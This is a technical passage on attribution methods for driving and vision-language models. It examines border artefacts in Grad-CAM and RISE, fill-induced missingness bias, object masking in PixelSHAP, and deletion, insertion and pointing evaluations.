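The two studies differ on DINOv2, where Cuttano and colleagues found the bias much weaker. This may be because their tests differ. A linear model can pick out a few position channels even if those channels hardly affect the overall similarity between patches. *AutoRASOR* (2026) found that the bias in DINOv3 was stronger in later layers, where engineers usually compute Grad-CAM.

None of these studies tested whether the encoder's position information affects driving decisions. A planner needs to know where objects are, so finding position information in the features does not by itself indicate a fault.

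### Border effects in Grad-CAM and RISE

Padding lines in the feature maps can carry over into a Grad-CAM map. Suppose one channel has the value 1 at a pedestrian and 0.6 along a padding line near the top of the frame. Grad-CAM applies one weight to the whole channel, so the line gets 60% of the pedestrian's score even if the later layers don't use it. A road sign on the line would get the same undeserved score. HiResCAM would avoid this error.

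This is an inference from the Grad-CAM formula, since Alsallakh and colleagues examined feature maps and detection scores, not attribution maps. The closest direct observation is in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), which tested RectGrad, another gradient-based method. Zero padding sometimes produced such high values along the border that RectGrad highlighted the border instead of the relevant features. Setting the border gradients to zero solved this but could make objects beside the border look faint. In a driving scene, this might affect a cyclist overtaking the car.

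A bright line in a map can show a real effect on the score. In the traffic-light detector, the lines raised the background score, so a map of that score should highlight them. An auditor can find such lines by computing the map for a blank or random image, but still has to test whether they affect the output.

RISE's masks may hide pixels near the border more than those at the centre, even though RISE doesn't use feature maps. The software has to enlarge a grid of random cells to cover the image, and if it treats everything beyond the grid as hidden, pixels near the border are less visible on average. Repeating the outermost cells instead makes every pixel equally visible on average.

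With a 7 by 7 grid and half the cells visible, average visibility would fall from 0.5 in the centre to about 0.43 at the middle of a side edge and 0.37 in a corner. Irrelevant road that scores 0.5 in the centre would then score about 0.43 at the edge and 0.37 in the corner.

Dividing by each pixel's own average visibility corrects for differences in visibility between pixels. *Explaining by Removing* includes this division in the RISE formula. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* omits it, so any difference in visibility would directly affect the score.

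A subtler effect remains even when average visibility is the same everywhere. The masks have soft edges because each pixel blends several neighbouring cells. Near the border, a pixel blends fewer different cells, so it is more often fully visible or fully hidden. Suppose the output $f$ equals the visibility of one tiny object. Its ordinary RISE score is then

$$S(\lambda)=p+\frac{\mathrm{Var}[M(\lambda)]}{p}$$

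where the variance is larger near the border. For the mask recipe that Petsiuk and colleagues describe, with a 7 by 7 grid, $p=0.5$ and repeated outer cells, the scores are:

| Position of the object | RISE | Debiased RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Middle of a side edge | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Corner | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The object has the same effect on the output in all three places, but its debiased score is about 60% higher in the corner than in the centre. Debiased RISE divides by $p(1-p)$, which is the correct variance only for masks without soft edges. Dividing by the actual variance at each pixel would give a score of 1 everywhere.

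These figures are calculations, not measurements on road scenes, and real models rarely respond in exact proportion to an object's visibility. SHAP avoids this problem when it switches each superpixel fully on or off.

### When position should matter

On a flat road, an object's position and size in the image both depend on its distance. For a camera at height $h$ with a focal length of $F$ pixels, an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ has these two measurements in the image:

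$$\text{base below the horizon}=\frac{Fh}{Z},\qquad \text{height in the image}=\frac{FH}{Z}$$

Nearer objects appear both lower in the frame and larger. For example, if a camera is 1.5 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a 1.75-metre-tall pedestrian 10 metres away appears 210 pixels tall, with their feet 180 pixels below the horizon. At 50 metres, the same pedestrian appears 42 pixels tall, with their feet 36 pixels below the horizon.

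The car's own lane is usually near the centre of a front camera's view. A pedestrian who appears low, large and central in the frame is probably close and in the car's path, so a good planner should respond strongly and a faithful map should show a high score. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues similarly suggest that filters that use padding to detect the border may be useful when the framing is fixed, as it is for a camera mounted on a car.

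Position can still mislead the model. If the road rises ahead, a pedestrian on the slope appears higher in the frame than one at the same distance on a flat road. A model that judged distance only from height in the frame would overestimate the pedestrian's distance and might brake too late. A map that gave the pedestrian a low score would then faithfully reflect the model's error.

### Shifting the image and moving the object

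One way to separate these cases is to move the object and measure, at each position, how much removing it changes the output and what score it gets on the map.

| Effect of removing the object | Score on the map | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with position | Changes in the same way | The model depends on position and the map shows it |
| Stays the same | Changes with position | The map has a position artefact |
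| Changes with position | Stays the same | The map misses the model's dependence on position |

The auditor still has to decide whether the model's dependence on position is reasonable. For a detector, the standard is fairly clear. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) states the property that a convolutional detector $\Phi$ should have if it is translation equivariant:

$$\Phi(\text{image shifted by } t)=\Phi(\text{image})+t$$

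If the image moves 20 pixels to the left, the predicted position of an object should move by the same amount. The blind spot violated this rule because shifting the image made the light disappear from the output. The rule does not apply to a planner, whose response should depend on where a pedestrian is.

The size of the shift matters because Grad-CAM uses a coarse grid. If the cells are 32 pixels wide, a shift of 10 pixels may move part of the pedestrian into another cell and change the score, even far from any border. A shift of 32 pixels keeps the pedestrian in the same position relative to the cell edges, so it is a better test of border effects. Detectors can also have their own grids. Alsallakh and colleagues still saw small, regular variations after they changed the padding, because the SSD proposes boxes from a fixed grid of positions.

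Shifting an image also leaves an empty strip along one side, which is another artificial border. Cropping two overlapping views from a larger frame avoids this. A vertical shift is also a problem for a planner because it resembles a camera tilt, which changes the apparent distance of every object.

Moving one object leaves the rest of the scene intact but changes the object's surroundings. The *ContextShift* benchmark (2026) measures how much detectors, including recent ones such as YOLO26 and RF-DETR, depend on this context. The black background that Zheng and colleagues used keeps the context constant but does not look like a road.

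In a road scene, the object's size also has to fit its new position. If an editor cuts out the pedestrian at 10 metres and pastes the figure at the 50-metre position without shrinking it, the pedestrian appears 8.75 metres tall. The planner's output might then change because of the figure's size rather than its position.

### Sums, means and maxima

Even with a perfect pixel map, an object's rank can depend on how the auditor combines the pixel scores. Suppose a lead car covers 40,000 pixels with an average score of 0.2, while a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels with an average score of 0.8. The car ranks first if the auditor sums the scores (8,000 to 800), but the pedestrian ranks first if the auditor averages them.

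| Object | Pixels | Mean score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 40,000 | 0.2 | 8,000 |
| Pedestrian | 1,000 | 0.8 | 800 |

The pedestrian ranks first by the mean, with four times the car's score, but the car ranks first by the sum, with ten times the pedestrian's. The auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same map about which object made the model brake.

Whether it makes sense to add up an object's pixel scores depends on what the scores mean. SHAP scores are shares of the output, so an object's shares can be added up, provided that each superpixel's share has been divided among its pixels and not copied to every pixel. A RISE score is an expected output, so a sum of RISE scores over thousands of pixels has no clear meaning. A sum of Grad-CAM scores grows with the object's area even when the underlying evidence comes from one coarse cell.

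A mean has the opposite weakness and can score a large object too low when the model relies on only a small part of it. Suppose the model brakes only because of the lead car's brake lights, which cover 2,000 of the car's 40,000 pixels and score 1, while the rest of the car scores 0. The car's mean is 0.05, so it would rank far below a small traffic sign with a mean of 0.3.

Taking the maximum would give the car a score of 1, but the score would then depend on a single pixel. Large objects would also tend to score higher when the map is noisy. On the 16 by 16 RISE grid used earlier, the car has the area of about seven cells. If these contain only independent noise, the highest will average about 1.35 standard errors above zero, while an object the size of one cell would average zero.

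An auditor should choose the scoring rule before looking at the map, then check whether another reasonable rule changes the ranking of objects. If it does, the map alone cannot show which object mattered more. Comparing the map with a simple baseline, such as picking the largest or most central object, also helps because those objects are often important in road scenes.

### Size and centre biases in vision-language models

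Removing objects from an image measures more directly how much a model depends on their size and position. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) tested 19 vision-language models this way in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description through Counterfactual Semantic Saliency*. They used an image generator to remove one object, or one group of similar objects, at a time from 307 everyday scenes, producing 1,306 edited images.

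Each model described the original and the edited image five times. Wen and colleagues converted the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compared every original description with every edited one. An object's counterfactual semantic saliency is

$$\mathrm{CSS}(o)=1-\text{average similarity between the two sets of descriptions}$$

A high score means that removing the object changed the description a lot. Each whole object is scored directly, so there is no need to choose between a sum and a mean. Wen and colleagues also collected 16,603 valid descriptions from 227 people, which gave them a human score for each object.

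The models identified the object that mattered most to people in 57% to 65% of scenes, while two groups of people agreed with each other in 73%. The models depended more than people did on objects that were large, central or distinct in contrast or colour, and less on whether the removed object was a person.

Wen and colleagues call the excessive reliance on size the main reason for the gap. Models that relied on size more than people did tended to be worse at identifying the most important object, with a correlation of −0.61 ($p=0.021$). For centrality, the correlation was only −0.23 and not significant. The evidence for size is suggestive but not conclusive, because it comes from 19 models, several of them from the same families, and would not be significant at the 5% level after a standard correction for testing four attributes.

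The bias does not seem to come from the image editing. Wen and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with a different editing model. They also checked whether removing larger objects caused more unintended changes elsewhere in the image, and found only a weak relationship (a correlation of −0.17 between object size and how well the rest of the image was preserved).

The study also compared these removal scores with Grad-CAM object scores on one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. To score each object, Wen and colleagues took the maximum Grad-CAM value over all the words in a description, then the maximum within the object's outline. The average rank correlation with the removal scores was −0.30, so objects that Grad-CAM ranked highly tended to matter less when removed. Random maps would give a correlation near zero, so the result suggests a systematic mismatch, but it covers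 only one model and one way of combining the scores. For two other methods, which predict what people notice in an image, switching between the maximum and the mean within each outline changed how often they found the most important object by 7 to 9 percentage points.

These results show a bias in how the models describe scenes, but they don't establish a bias in driving. The scenes did not come from a driving dataset, and the models had to guess in one sentence what was happening. In traffic, relying on size may be reasonable because near objects look larger, but responding weakly to people would be dangerous.

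The method would also need changes for a crowded street. Wen and colleagues merged objects with the same label if they were less than 30 pixels apart, and excluded objects that covered more than 30% of the image. At a junction, the first rule could merge a row of parked cars or a group of pedestrians into one object, and the second could exclude a truck directly ahead.

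## Filling removed pixels and covering neighbouring objects

RISE and KernelSHAP measure a region's influence by hiding it. The model may respond to the pixels that replace the region, and the mask may cover part of a neighbouring object, whose influence then counts towards the wrong score.

Let $x$ be the camera frame, $x_{\text{gone}}$ the same scene without the object, and $x_{\text{fill}}$ the frame with a patch over the object. The drop in output that a masking method measures has two parts:

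$$f(x)-f(x_{\text{fill}})=\underbrace{f(x)-f(x_{\text{gone}})}_{\text{effect of the object}}+\underbrace{f(x_{\text{gone}})-f(x_{\text{fill}})}_{\text{effect of the fill}}$$

Suppose the braking score is 0.8 with a lead car ahead and would be 0.2 on the empty road. If the model responds to a black patch much as it would to a vehicle, covering the car might lower the score only to 0.7. The car then seems to contribute 0.1, although its true effect is 0.6. The same error can assign influence to an object that has none. On the empty road, a black patch over a litter bin at the kerb might raise the score from 0.2 to 0.5. The bin would then get a score of −0.3, which wrongly suggests that its presence made the model less likely to brake.

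### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named and measured the fill's effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, using 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for training image classifiers. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the removed patches black. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, they deleted the patches from the input.

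When black patches replaced a random half of each photograph, ResNet-50 often predicted one of a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". These labels make some sense for a picture covered in black squares, which suggests that the network was classifying the pattern of the mask. The transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes roughly as before.

Removing the evidence for a prediction should change it, so Jain and colleagues also removed the least relevant patches first, using a saliency map as a rough guide to relevance. ResNet-50's predictions still changed quickly, and by the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions had little relation to the original ones. When the transformer's prediction changed, it tended to change to a related class.

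The same problem appeared when the masks covered whole people. In 21,634 COCO photographs of people, Jain and colleagues removed the area inside each person's box, except where it overlapped the box of another kind of object. They then compared which other objects a convolutional network and a transformer reported before and after the removal. The lists changed more for the convolutional network. Some changes may be legitimate, since a person's pose can help a network recognise a tennis racket, but the same people were removed for both networks.

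RISE and KernelSHAP hide enough of the image for this bias to be large. RISE normally hides about half of the image at once. In KernelSHAP with 49 superpixels, images with most superpixels hidden carry half of the finite weight in the fit. The bias was smaller with very large patches, so it may also be smaller for RISE's larger, soft-edged cells. Jain and colleagues did not test RISE or a driving model.

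### Explanations that change with the fill

They did test LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs as KernelSHAP does, but with different weights. They explained every photograph eight times, each time with a different fill colour: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta. They then compared the highest-ranked patches from each explanation across all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random rankings would.

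Some of these fill colours also have a meaning in a road scene. For example, a red fill over a green traffic light removes the green signal and may add a red one.

A second experiment removed the highest-ranked patches and recorded how soon the prediction changed. Removing patches in the order given by a good explanation should change the prediction sooner than removing them in a random order. ResNet-50's own LIME explanation did no better on that model than a random ranking or an explanation made for the transformer, whereas the transformer's own explanation clearly worked best on the transformer.

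The ResNet-50 result does not prove that the model's explanations were random, because the experiment used black patches, which could change the prediction whatever they covered. Even a good explanation might have failed the test. The disagreement between colours is better evidence against the explanations because it does not depend on this removal step.

Training can reduce the bias. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out, and the retrained network's explanations then did better than the others. But retraining changes the network's weights, so an auditor who has to explain a finished driving model cannot assume that the retrained copy relies on the same objects.

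### Dropping transformer tokens

A vision transformer can process an image with patches left out because its attention layers accept a set of tokens of any size. To hide a region, Jain and colleagues delete its tokens after adding the position embeddings and before the first attention layer. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, and no fill is needed.

Dropping the tokens of removed patches makes the explanations identical for every fill colour, simply because no colour is used. Better evidence for the method is that the transformer gives sensible answers on incomplete images and did well in the removal experiment. Part of the advantage comes from the architecture. When Jain and colleagues painted patches black for the transformer too, it still had much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than with dropped tokens.

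Token dropping is less precise for small objects because it removes the whole token for any patch that overlaps the target region. A pedestrian 12 pixels wide and 36 tall touches three to eight 16-by-16-pixel patches, depending on its position on the grid. The deleted area is therefore about 1.8 to 4.7 times the area of the pedestrian's bounding box, and it may include part of a neighbouring car.

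The stage at which information is removed also matters in a driving model. Some models first process the image with one network and then pass a smaller number of tokens to a language model. Deleting one of these tokens may not remove all the information about the pedestrian, because attention in the first network has already spread it to other tokens. If the first network is convolutional, it needs a complete grid and cannot skip patches.

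Even a clean deletion of tokens gives the model an incomplete image, while the audit question requires an image of an empty road. The model could also, in principle, use the position and shape of the gap left by the missing tokens.

### Correcting the output instead

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) correct the network's output without changing the image fill or the network itself. Their method, MCal, adjusts the logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities.

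1. Hide a set fraction of many training images and record the model's logits $z$ for each masked copy.
2. Fit a linear correction, $R(z)=Wz+b$, so that the corrected output for the masked copy matches the class that the model predicted for the full image.
3. Repeat this for other fractions. For images, the researchers fitted 16 corrections, from nothing hidden to 15/16 hidden.
4. Run LIME or SHAP as usual, but apply the correction for the nearest fraction to every output.

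A model with four driving actions would need only 20 numbers per correction, 16 in $W$ and four in $b$. The fitting problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local solution. Fitting took five seconds or less in the tests that Sridhar and colleagues timed.

MCal was tested on eight medical datasets: three of images, two of exam questions and three of tables. The paper's example of the problem shows that black fill can affect transformers too. A vision transformer correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan, but its answer changes to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas, although the tumour is still visible.

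MCal often reduced the measured bias more than retraining the model or modifying the transformer to ignore hidden patches. On the brain scans, it also made LIME and SHAP better at finding regions that were enough to preserve the model's confidence. Much of MCal's advantage over retraining seems to come from using a separate correction for each fraction, since a single correction usually did worse than retraining. Using a model's built-in support for missing values increased the bias in two of the three tabular datasets.

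The measure of success has a weakness that would matter in driving. Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model predicts each class on masked and full images:

$$\text{bias}=\sum_c P_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{masked}}(c)}{P_{\text{full}}(c)}$$

The formula can give a nonzero bias for a model that behaves correctly, because it counts any change in the class frequencies as a fault. For example, a model might brake exactly when a pedestrian is visible and not respond to the fill. If half of the frames contain one pedestrian, and the masks hide that pedestrian half the time, the model correctly brakes in 50% of full frames and 25% of masked ones. The formula still gives a bias of 0.13.

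Fitting the correction would then make this model's explanation less accurate. One third of the masked frames in which the model does not brake originally contained a pedestrian, so the best correction gives all of these frames a braking probability of 1/3. This lowers the measured effect of hiding the pedestrian from 1 to 2/3, although 1 was correct. However, Sridhar and colleagues found that the skew in their medical model persisted when masks avoided the centre of the scan, where tumours were most likely, so hidden tumours cannot explain all of it.

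An output correction such as MCal also does not use a patch's location. If a black patch that looks like a car in the lane produces the same logits as a visible car in another masked frame, MCal gives both frames the same corrected output. It can remove an average tendency to brake at black patches, but not an error that occurs only when the patch is on the road.

Applying MCal to a trajectory planner would require further changes, because a planned path has no classes or logits. MCal also needs access to the logits, which some commercial models do not provide. With many classes, it may overfit the training images, because each correction for 1,000 classes would need about a million parameters. Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler correction in such cases.

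### Five fills for one car

Suppose a nearly black car, with an average brightness of 25 on a scale from 0 to 255, has stopped in the ego vehicle's lane. Replacing its pixels with black changes them by 25 on average. The same fill would change the pixels of a white van with a brightness of 220 by 220, almost nine times as much. The dark car could therefore get a lower score even if both vehicles had the same effect on the model's braking output.

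| Fill | What appears in the car's place | Likely error in the car's score |
|---|---|---|
| Black | A dark shape without windows or lights | Too low if the shape still resembles a vehicle |
| Grey | A flat patch, perhaps close to the road's colour | Small on plain asphalt, larger over lane markings or a kerb |
| Blur | A soft, dark blob with a red glow at the tail lights | Too low, because part of the evidence remains |
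| Noise | A speckled patch unlike anything on a road | Hard to predict |
| Generated background | Road that looks real, or possibly another car | Small if the background is right, too low if another car appears |

These are predictions for one scene, not measurements. Jain and colleagues found that filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour at every pixel gave results close to those for black, so their measurements give no reason to prefer another simple colour. Sridhar and colleagues also found that average-colour fills worked inconsistently.

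Blur reduced the bias in ResNet-50, but people could still roughly recognise the subject of a completely blurred photograph. Blur also hides large objects less well than small ones. Jain and colleagues used a blur that mixes each pixel with others up to 10 pixels away in each direction. A pedestrian 12 pixels wide would blend with the background, but most pixels in a car 300 pixels wide would blend only with other parts of the car, leaving its general colour and shape visible.

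Two audits that both report a "zero baseline" may have used different fills, because many networks subtract an average colour from the image before processing it. A fill of zero is black if the software applies the mask before this subtraction, but it is the average colour, usually a grey or brown, if the software applies the mask afterwards.

As a simple control, the auditor can place the same patch on a similar stretch of empty road and measure how much the output changes. If a black rectangle raises the braking score there, it probably also hides some of the effect of removing a real car. This control is approximate because the patch may have a different effect beside a pedestrian or under a traffic light. The auditor can also repeat the audit with several fills. If the ranking of the objects depends on the fill, the auditor cannot attribute the ranking to the driving model alone.

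### Boxes, outlines and the object in front

Overlap between objects causes attribution errors even with a perfect fill. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in front of a parked car, entirely inside the car's bounding box, and the model's braking score depends only on the pedestrian. The score is 0.9 when the pedestrian is visible and 0.1 otherwise. A rectangular mask over the car also covers the pedestrian, so the score falls by 0.8, and the method wrongly attributes this fall to the car.

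A mask that follows the car's visible outline avoids this error because it leaves the pedestrian in place, but it also leaves a car-shaped patch. Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, warns that such silhouettes often let a model recognise the hidden object. If a dark patch has a car's roofline and wheel arches, the model may still recognise it as a car, which would make the car's score too low.

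A mask that follows the car's outline also leaves the car's shadow on the road and may leave its reflection in a shop window or on wet asphalt. If the model relies on these traces, hiding the car's own pixels will not show how the model would behave without the car. Extending the mask to cover the shadow can also hide a pedestrian standing in it.

The frame may contain no evidence of what should replace the removed object. A parked van might hide an empty pavement or a child about to cross. The lead car might hide a second stopped car, in which case the ego vehicle would still have to brake. "The same scene without the van" therefore describes many scenes, and a realistic fill can show only one of them. Earlier frames may show part of the hidden area, but a pedestrian could have moved into it since.

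The auditor can avoid some of this uncertainty by asking a narrower question, such as whether the model would brake if an empty road lay behind the lead car. The answer then applies only to that case. Using an algorithm to generate the most likely background also limits the answer to one background, although the user may not notice.

### Neighbours that the model really uses

A neighbour's influence can be real rather than an artefact, since a model may recognise a half-hidden cyclist partly by the bicycle. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz et al., 2019) presents a method for finding the context that segmentation networks use in this way.

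Grid saliency keeps the object of interest visible and replaces everything around it with a constant colour. It then searches for the smallest part of the surroundings that it must restore for the network to label the object as before. If $R$ is the object's area, $c$ is the label and $x_M$ is the image with the object and the context $M$ visible, the method minimises

$$\lambda\lVert M\rVert_1+\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{u\in R}\max\big(0,\,f_c(x)_u-f_c(x_M)_u\big)$$

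The first term penalises a large context. The second penalises any drop in the network's confidence in the label from its level on the full image. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If the object alone is enough to maintain that confidence, $M$ can be empty.

Hoyer and colleagues applied the method to 500 images from Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes. The table shows the share of important context in some of the object classes, for correct labels and several kinds of mistake. Classes not shown make up the rest of each row.

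| True class | Network's label | Bicycle | Car | Person | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 5% | 11% | 24% |
| Person | Person | 3% | 9% | 5% | 22% |
| Person | Rider | 18% | 4% | 15% | 13% |
| Person | Car | 1% | 32% | 19% | 11% |
| Car | Person | 1% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

Bicycles made up more of the context when the network labelled someone a rider, correctly or not. In one image, the network labelled a rider's legs correctly but the upper body "person". The bicycle was important for the label on the legs but not for the one on the upper body. In another image, the network labelled part of someone pushing a stroller "rider", and the map for that part highlighted the arms and the stroller's handles. Hoyer and colleagues suggest that the pose of the arms and the handles' resemblance to bicycle handlebars may have caused the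 mistake.

If masking a bicycle changes the label the network gives its rider, the network may have used the bicycle to classify the rider, or the mask may have covered the rider's legs. Grid saliency rules out the second explanation by keeping every pixel of the rider visible.

It does not rule out missingness bias, because the surroundings are still a constant colour. The method also restores context on a grid of only 16 by 32 cells, so a cell beside a rider may contain both bicycle and road. Hoyer and colleagues compared the results with the classes that normally surround each object. The context found for riders contained more bicycle and less road, vegetation and building than their normal surroundings, so nearness alone does not explain the result.

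The figures for mistakes are harder to interpret. Other traffic may have hidden the bicycle more often when the network labelled a rider "person", which would also lower the bicycle's share. Where people and cars overlap, some mistakes may just be misplaced borders between them. Removing the bicycle from scenes with correctly labelled riders would test its influence more directly.

Grid saliency also finds the smallest context that is enough to keep a label, which is not what the auditor wants to know. If either the bicycle or the rider's helmet-wearing companions would be enough, the result may include only one of them. The other can then look irrelevant, even though it would preserve the label equally well.

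### PixelSHAP's mask, step by step

PixelSHAP, which makes each detected object a single player, tries to combine the full cover of a box with the precision of an outline. Its mask is called Bounding Box with Overlap Avoidance (BBOA). *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* describes the procedure:

1. A detector finds the objects and gives each a box. If it does not also provide outlines, a segmentation model draws them.
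2. To hide an object, cover its whole box.
3. Find every other object whose outline enters that box.
4. Restore the pixels inside those outlines.
5. Ask the vision-language model the same question about the masked image, and measure how similar the new answer is to the original.
6. Repeat this with different groups of objects hidden, and combine the similarities into Shapley values.

With the parked car and the pedestrian in front of it, the three kinds of mask have these effects:

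| Mask | When it hides the car | When it hides the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Box | The pedestrian disappears too | Part of the car disappears too |
| Exact outline | A car-shaped patch remains and the pedestrian is intact | A person-shaped patch remains on the car |
| BBOA | A rectangular patch remains and the pedestrian is intact | A person-shaped patch remains on the car |

BBOA solves the problem for the car, but for the pedestrian it gives the same result as covering the exact outline. It covers the pedestrian's box, then restores the visible parts of the car inside that box. Because the car completely surrounds the pedestrian, only the pedestrian's silhouette stays covered. The paper's claim that BBOA ensures complete removal therefore does not hold for an object in front of a larger one, which is common in traffic.

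BBOA can restore only objects that the detector has found. If the detector missed a traffic cone or a child, they disappear along with the box, as do lane markings and other parts of the background, and BBOA attributes their effect to the target.

The patch itself can also affect the answers in step 5. If the model starts its new answer by mentioning a black rectangle, the wording becomes less similar to the original, regardless of what the rectangle covers. Goldshmidt measures similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computing the cosine between the two lists. This measure may change little when the answer switches from "yield" to "do not yield", since most of the words stay the same.

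To save time, PixelSHAP first hides each object on its own, then hides a sample of larger groups. Goldshmidt reports a 92% correlation between single-object scores and exact Shapley values, but cites earlier work on text prompts for this figure. With two redundant red lights, hiding one at a time would give each a score of zero instead of its Shapley value of 1/2.

The number of larger groups therefore matters, and the traffic paper gives inconsistent figures. It reports 100 to 300 runs of the model for scenes with 10 to 15 objects, but elsewhere gives the number of runs as two to three times the number of objects, which would be only 20 to 45. Processing an image takes 35 to 65 seconds.

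### PixelSHAP's results in traffic

The traffic test used 250 images from BDD10K, part of a public collection of American driving videos. *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* reports the results as Recall@1, the share of cases in which the highest-scoring object was the one the three annotators had chosen. The anonymous review copy on the website of the workshop, which was part of the ICCV 2025 conference, gives these figures:

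| Model | BBOA | Exact outline | Box | RISE-Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.8% | 59.2% | 55.7% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.7% | 62.1% | 59.4% | 47.6% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 45.6% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 55.8% | 56.1% | 53.4% | 44.8% |

RISE-Objects hides random groups of whole objects instead of random grid cells. Two simpler baselines do not run the vision-language model. One chooses the largest object and was right in 38.4% of cases, and the other chooses the object closest to the centre and was right in 31.7%.

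BBOA and the plain box differ only in whether they restore the neighbours, so comparing them isolates the effect of covering other objects. Restoring the neighbours improved the result for all four models, by 2.4 to 8.1 percentage points. BBOA's advantage over exact outlines was smaller, averaging 1.9 points, and Llama did slightly better with outlines. For GPT-4o, the difference of 4.6 points is about 12 of the 250 images. The paper describes the fill for exact outlines only as "neutral background or inpainting", so some of the difference between BBOA and outlines may come from the fill.

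In a separate test on COCO photographs, plain boxes changed GPT-4o's answers more than the other masks did. Goldshmidt reports that hiding the top-ranked object lowered the similarity score by 30.3 with boxes, 27.6 with BBOA and 24.8 with exact outlines. But boxes had the lowest Recall@1, at 53.2%, compared with 60.6% for BBOA and 57.6% for outlines. A large change in the output may simply mean that the mask covered more of the scene.

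PixelSHAP with BBOA beat RISE-Objects by 7.6 to 20.7 points. The scoring rule alone probably does not explain a gap this large, since debiased RISE and the Shapley rule give the same scores in some cases, such as when two cues are redundant. A likelier reason is that PixelSHAP hides one object at a time and leaves the rest of the scene intact, whereas RISE-Objects hides many objects at once in random groups. The two methods may also have used different numbers of masks, but the paper does not report the number for RISE-Objects.

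All these figures measure plausibility, because the reference answers are people's choices, not objects the model is known to have used. The higher figures for GPT-4o and Gemini may mean that these models relied on the chosen objects more often, but the test cannot establish this.

The choice of objects may also have favoured prominent ones. According to the paper, the annotators picked objects at random. In a scene with ten objects, the largest would then be the right answer about 10% of the time, far below the 38.4% that the baseline achieved. Perhaps the scenes had few objects, or perhaps the annotators preferred large ones. The paper kept only scenes on which the annotators largely agreed, which could also have favoured large objects. It describes a random-choice baseline that would help settle this, but the results do not include it.

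It is also unclear who annotated the COCO test. Goldshmidt states that GPT-4o wrote the questions and chose the target objects. The traffic paper attributes the annotations to people, yet it reports exactly the same Recall@1 figures for PixelSHAP. The two accounts cannot both be true of the same results. If GPT-4o chose the targets, its score partly measures agreement with its own choices.

*Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* gives no figure for the decline in scenes with more than 15 objects, where objects often hid one another. It did test inaccurate outlines by shifting their borders by 10% to 30%, and reports a drop of 8% to 15% under moderate errors. If this drop is relative, GPT-4o's 63.8% would fall to about 54–59%, cancelling BBOA's advantage over accurate exact outlines. Outlines are especially hard to draw in crowds, where BBOA needs them to decide which pixels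 belong to the neighbours. If a neighbour's outline is too large, it can restore part of the object that the mask was meant to hide.

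## Tests in which the right answer is known

The PixelSHAP tests measured plausibility by comparing the maps with people's choices. To measure faithfulness, researchers have to know what the model relied on. They can build that answer into the test, for example by training a model to depend on a planted marker. More often they use deletion, insertion and pointing scores, which work with any model and image but can rank explanation methods wrongly.

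### Deletion and insertion scores

A deletion test removes pixels from an image in order of their scores on the map, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test. The usual summary is the area under the output curve, so a low deletion score and a high insertion score are good.

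Both tests feed the model altered images, so they have the same fill problem as RISE and KernelSHAP. Suppose a model gives a braking score of 0.9 because of a pedestrian on the crossing. Blacking out the pedestrian lowers the score only to 0.6, because the black patch looks like an obstacle. Black patches over some lane markings lower it to 0.3, although the score would still be 0.9 on a road without markings. A map that ranks the markings above the pedestrian then gets the better deletion score.

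Starting from a blurred image avoids some of the sharp edges but doesn't solve the whole problem. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) shows an insertion test on a photograph of an aeroplane. The classifier's probability for "aeroplane" jumped from close to zero to nearly one when the test restored a few more pixels to a partly restored image. Such a jump may reflect when the picture starts to look normal more than the importance of the last pixels added.

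RISE also has an advantage in a deletion test that uses black pixels, because it computes its scores by blacking out parts of the image. If the model responds strongly to black patches, that response affects the map and the test in the same way.

Redundant cues can make the insertion and deletion scores contradict each other. Suppose either of two red lights is enough to make the model brake, and a map ranks the left light first and the right light last. In the insertion test, the braking score reaches its maximum as soon as the left light returns, so the map scores almost perfectly. In the deletion test, the model keeps braking until the right light disappears at the end, so the same map scores very poorly.

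### Pointing scores

The "pointing game" counts how often the hottest point of a map falls on the labelled object. It doesn't alter the image, so there is no need to choose a fill for removed pixels. But it measures plausibility, since a map that highlights the object passes whether or not the model used that object.

Li and colleagues compared seven methods, not including SHAP, on two collections of everyday photographs, using the classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. The table gives average scores for four of them. The "hot area" is every pixel with a value above half of the map's maximum.

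| Method | Hottest point on the object | Share of hot area on the object | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.754 | 0.577 | 0.430 |
| RISE | 0.750 | 0.217 | 0.434 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.557 | 0.458 | 0.286 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.551 | 0.470 | 0.384 |

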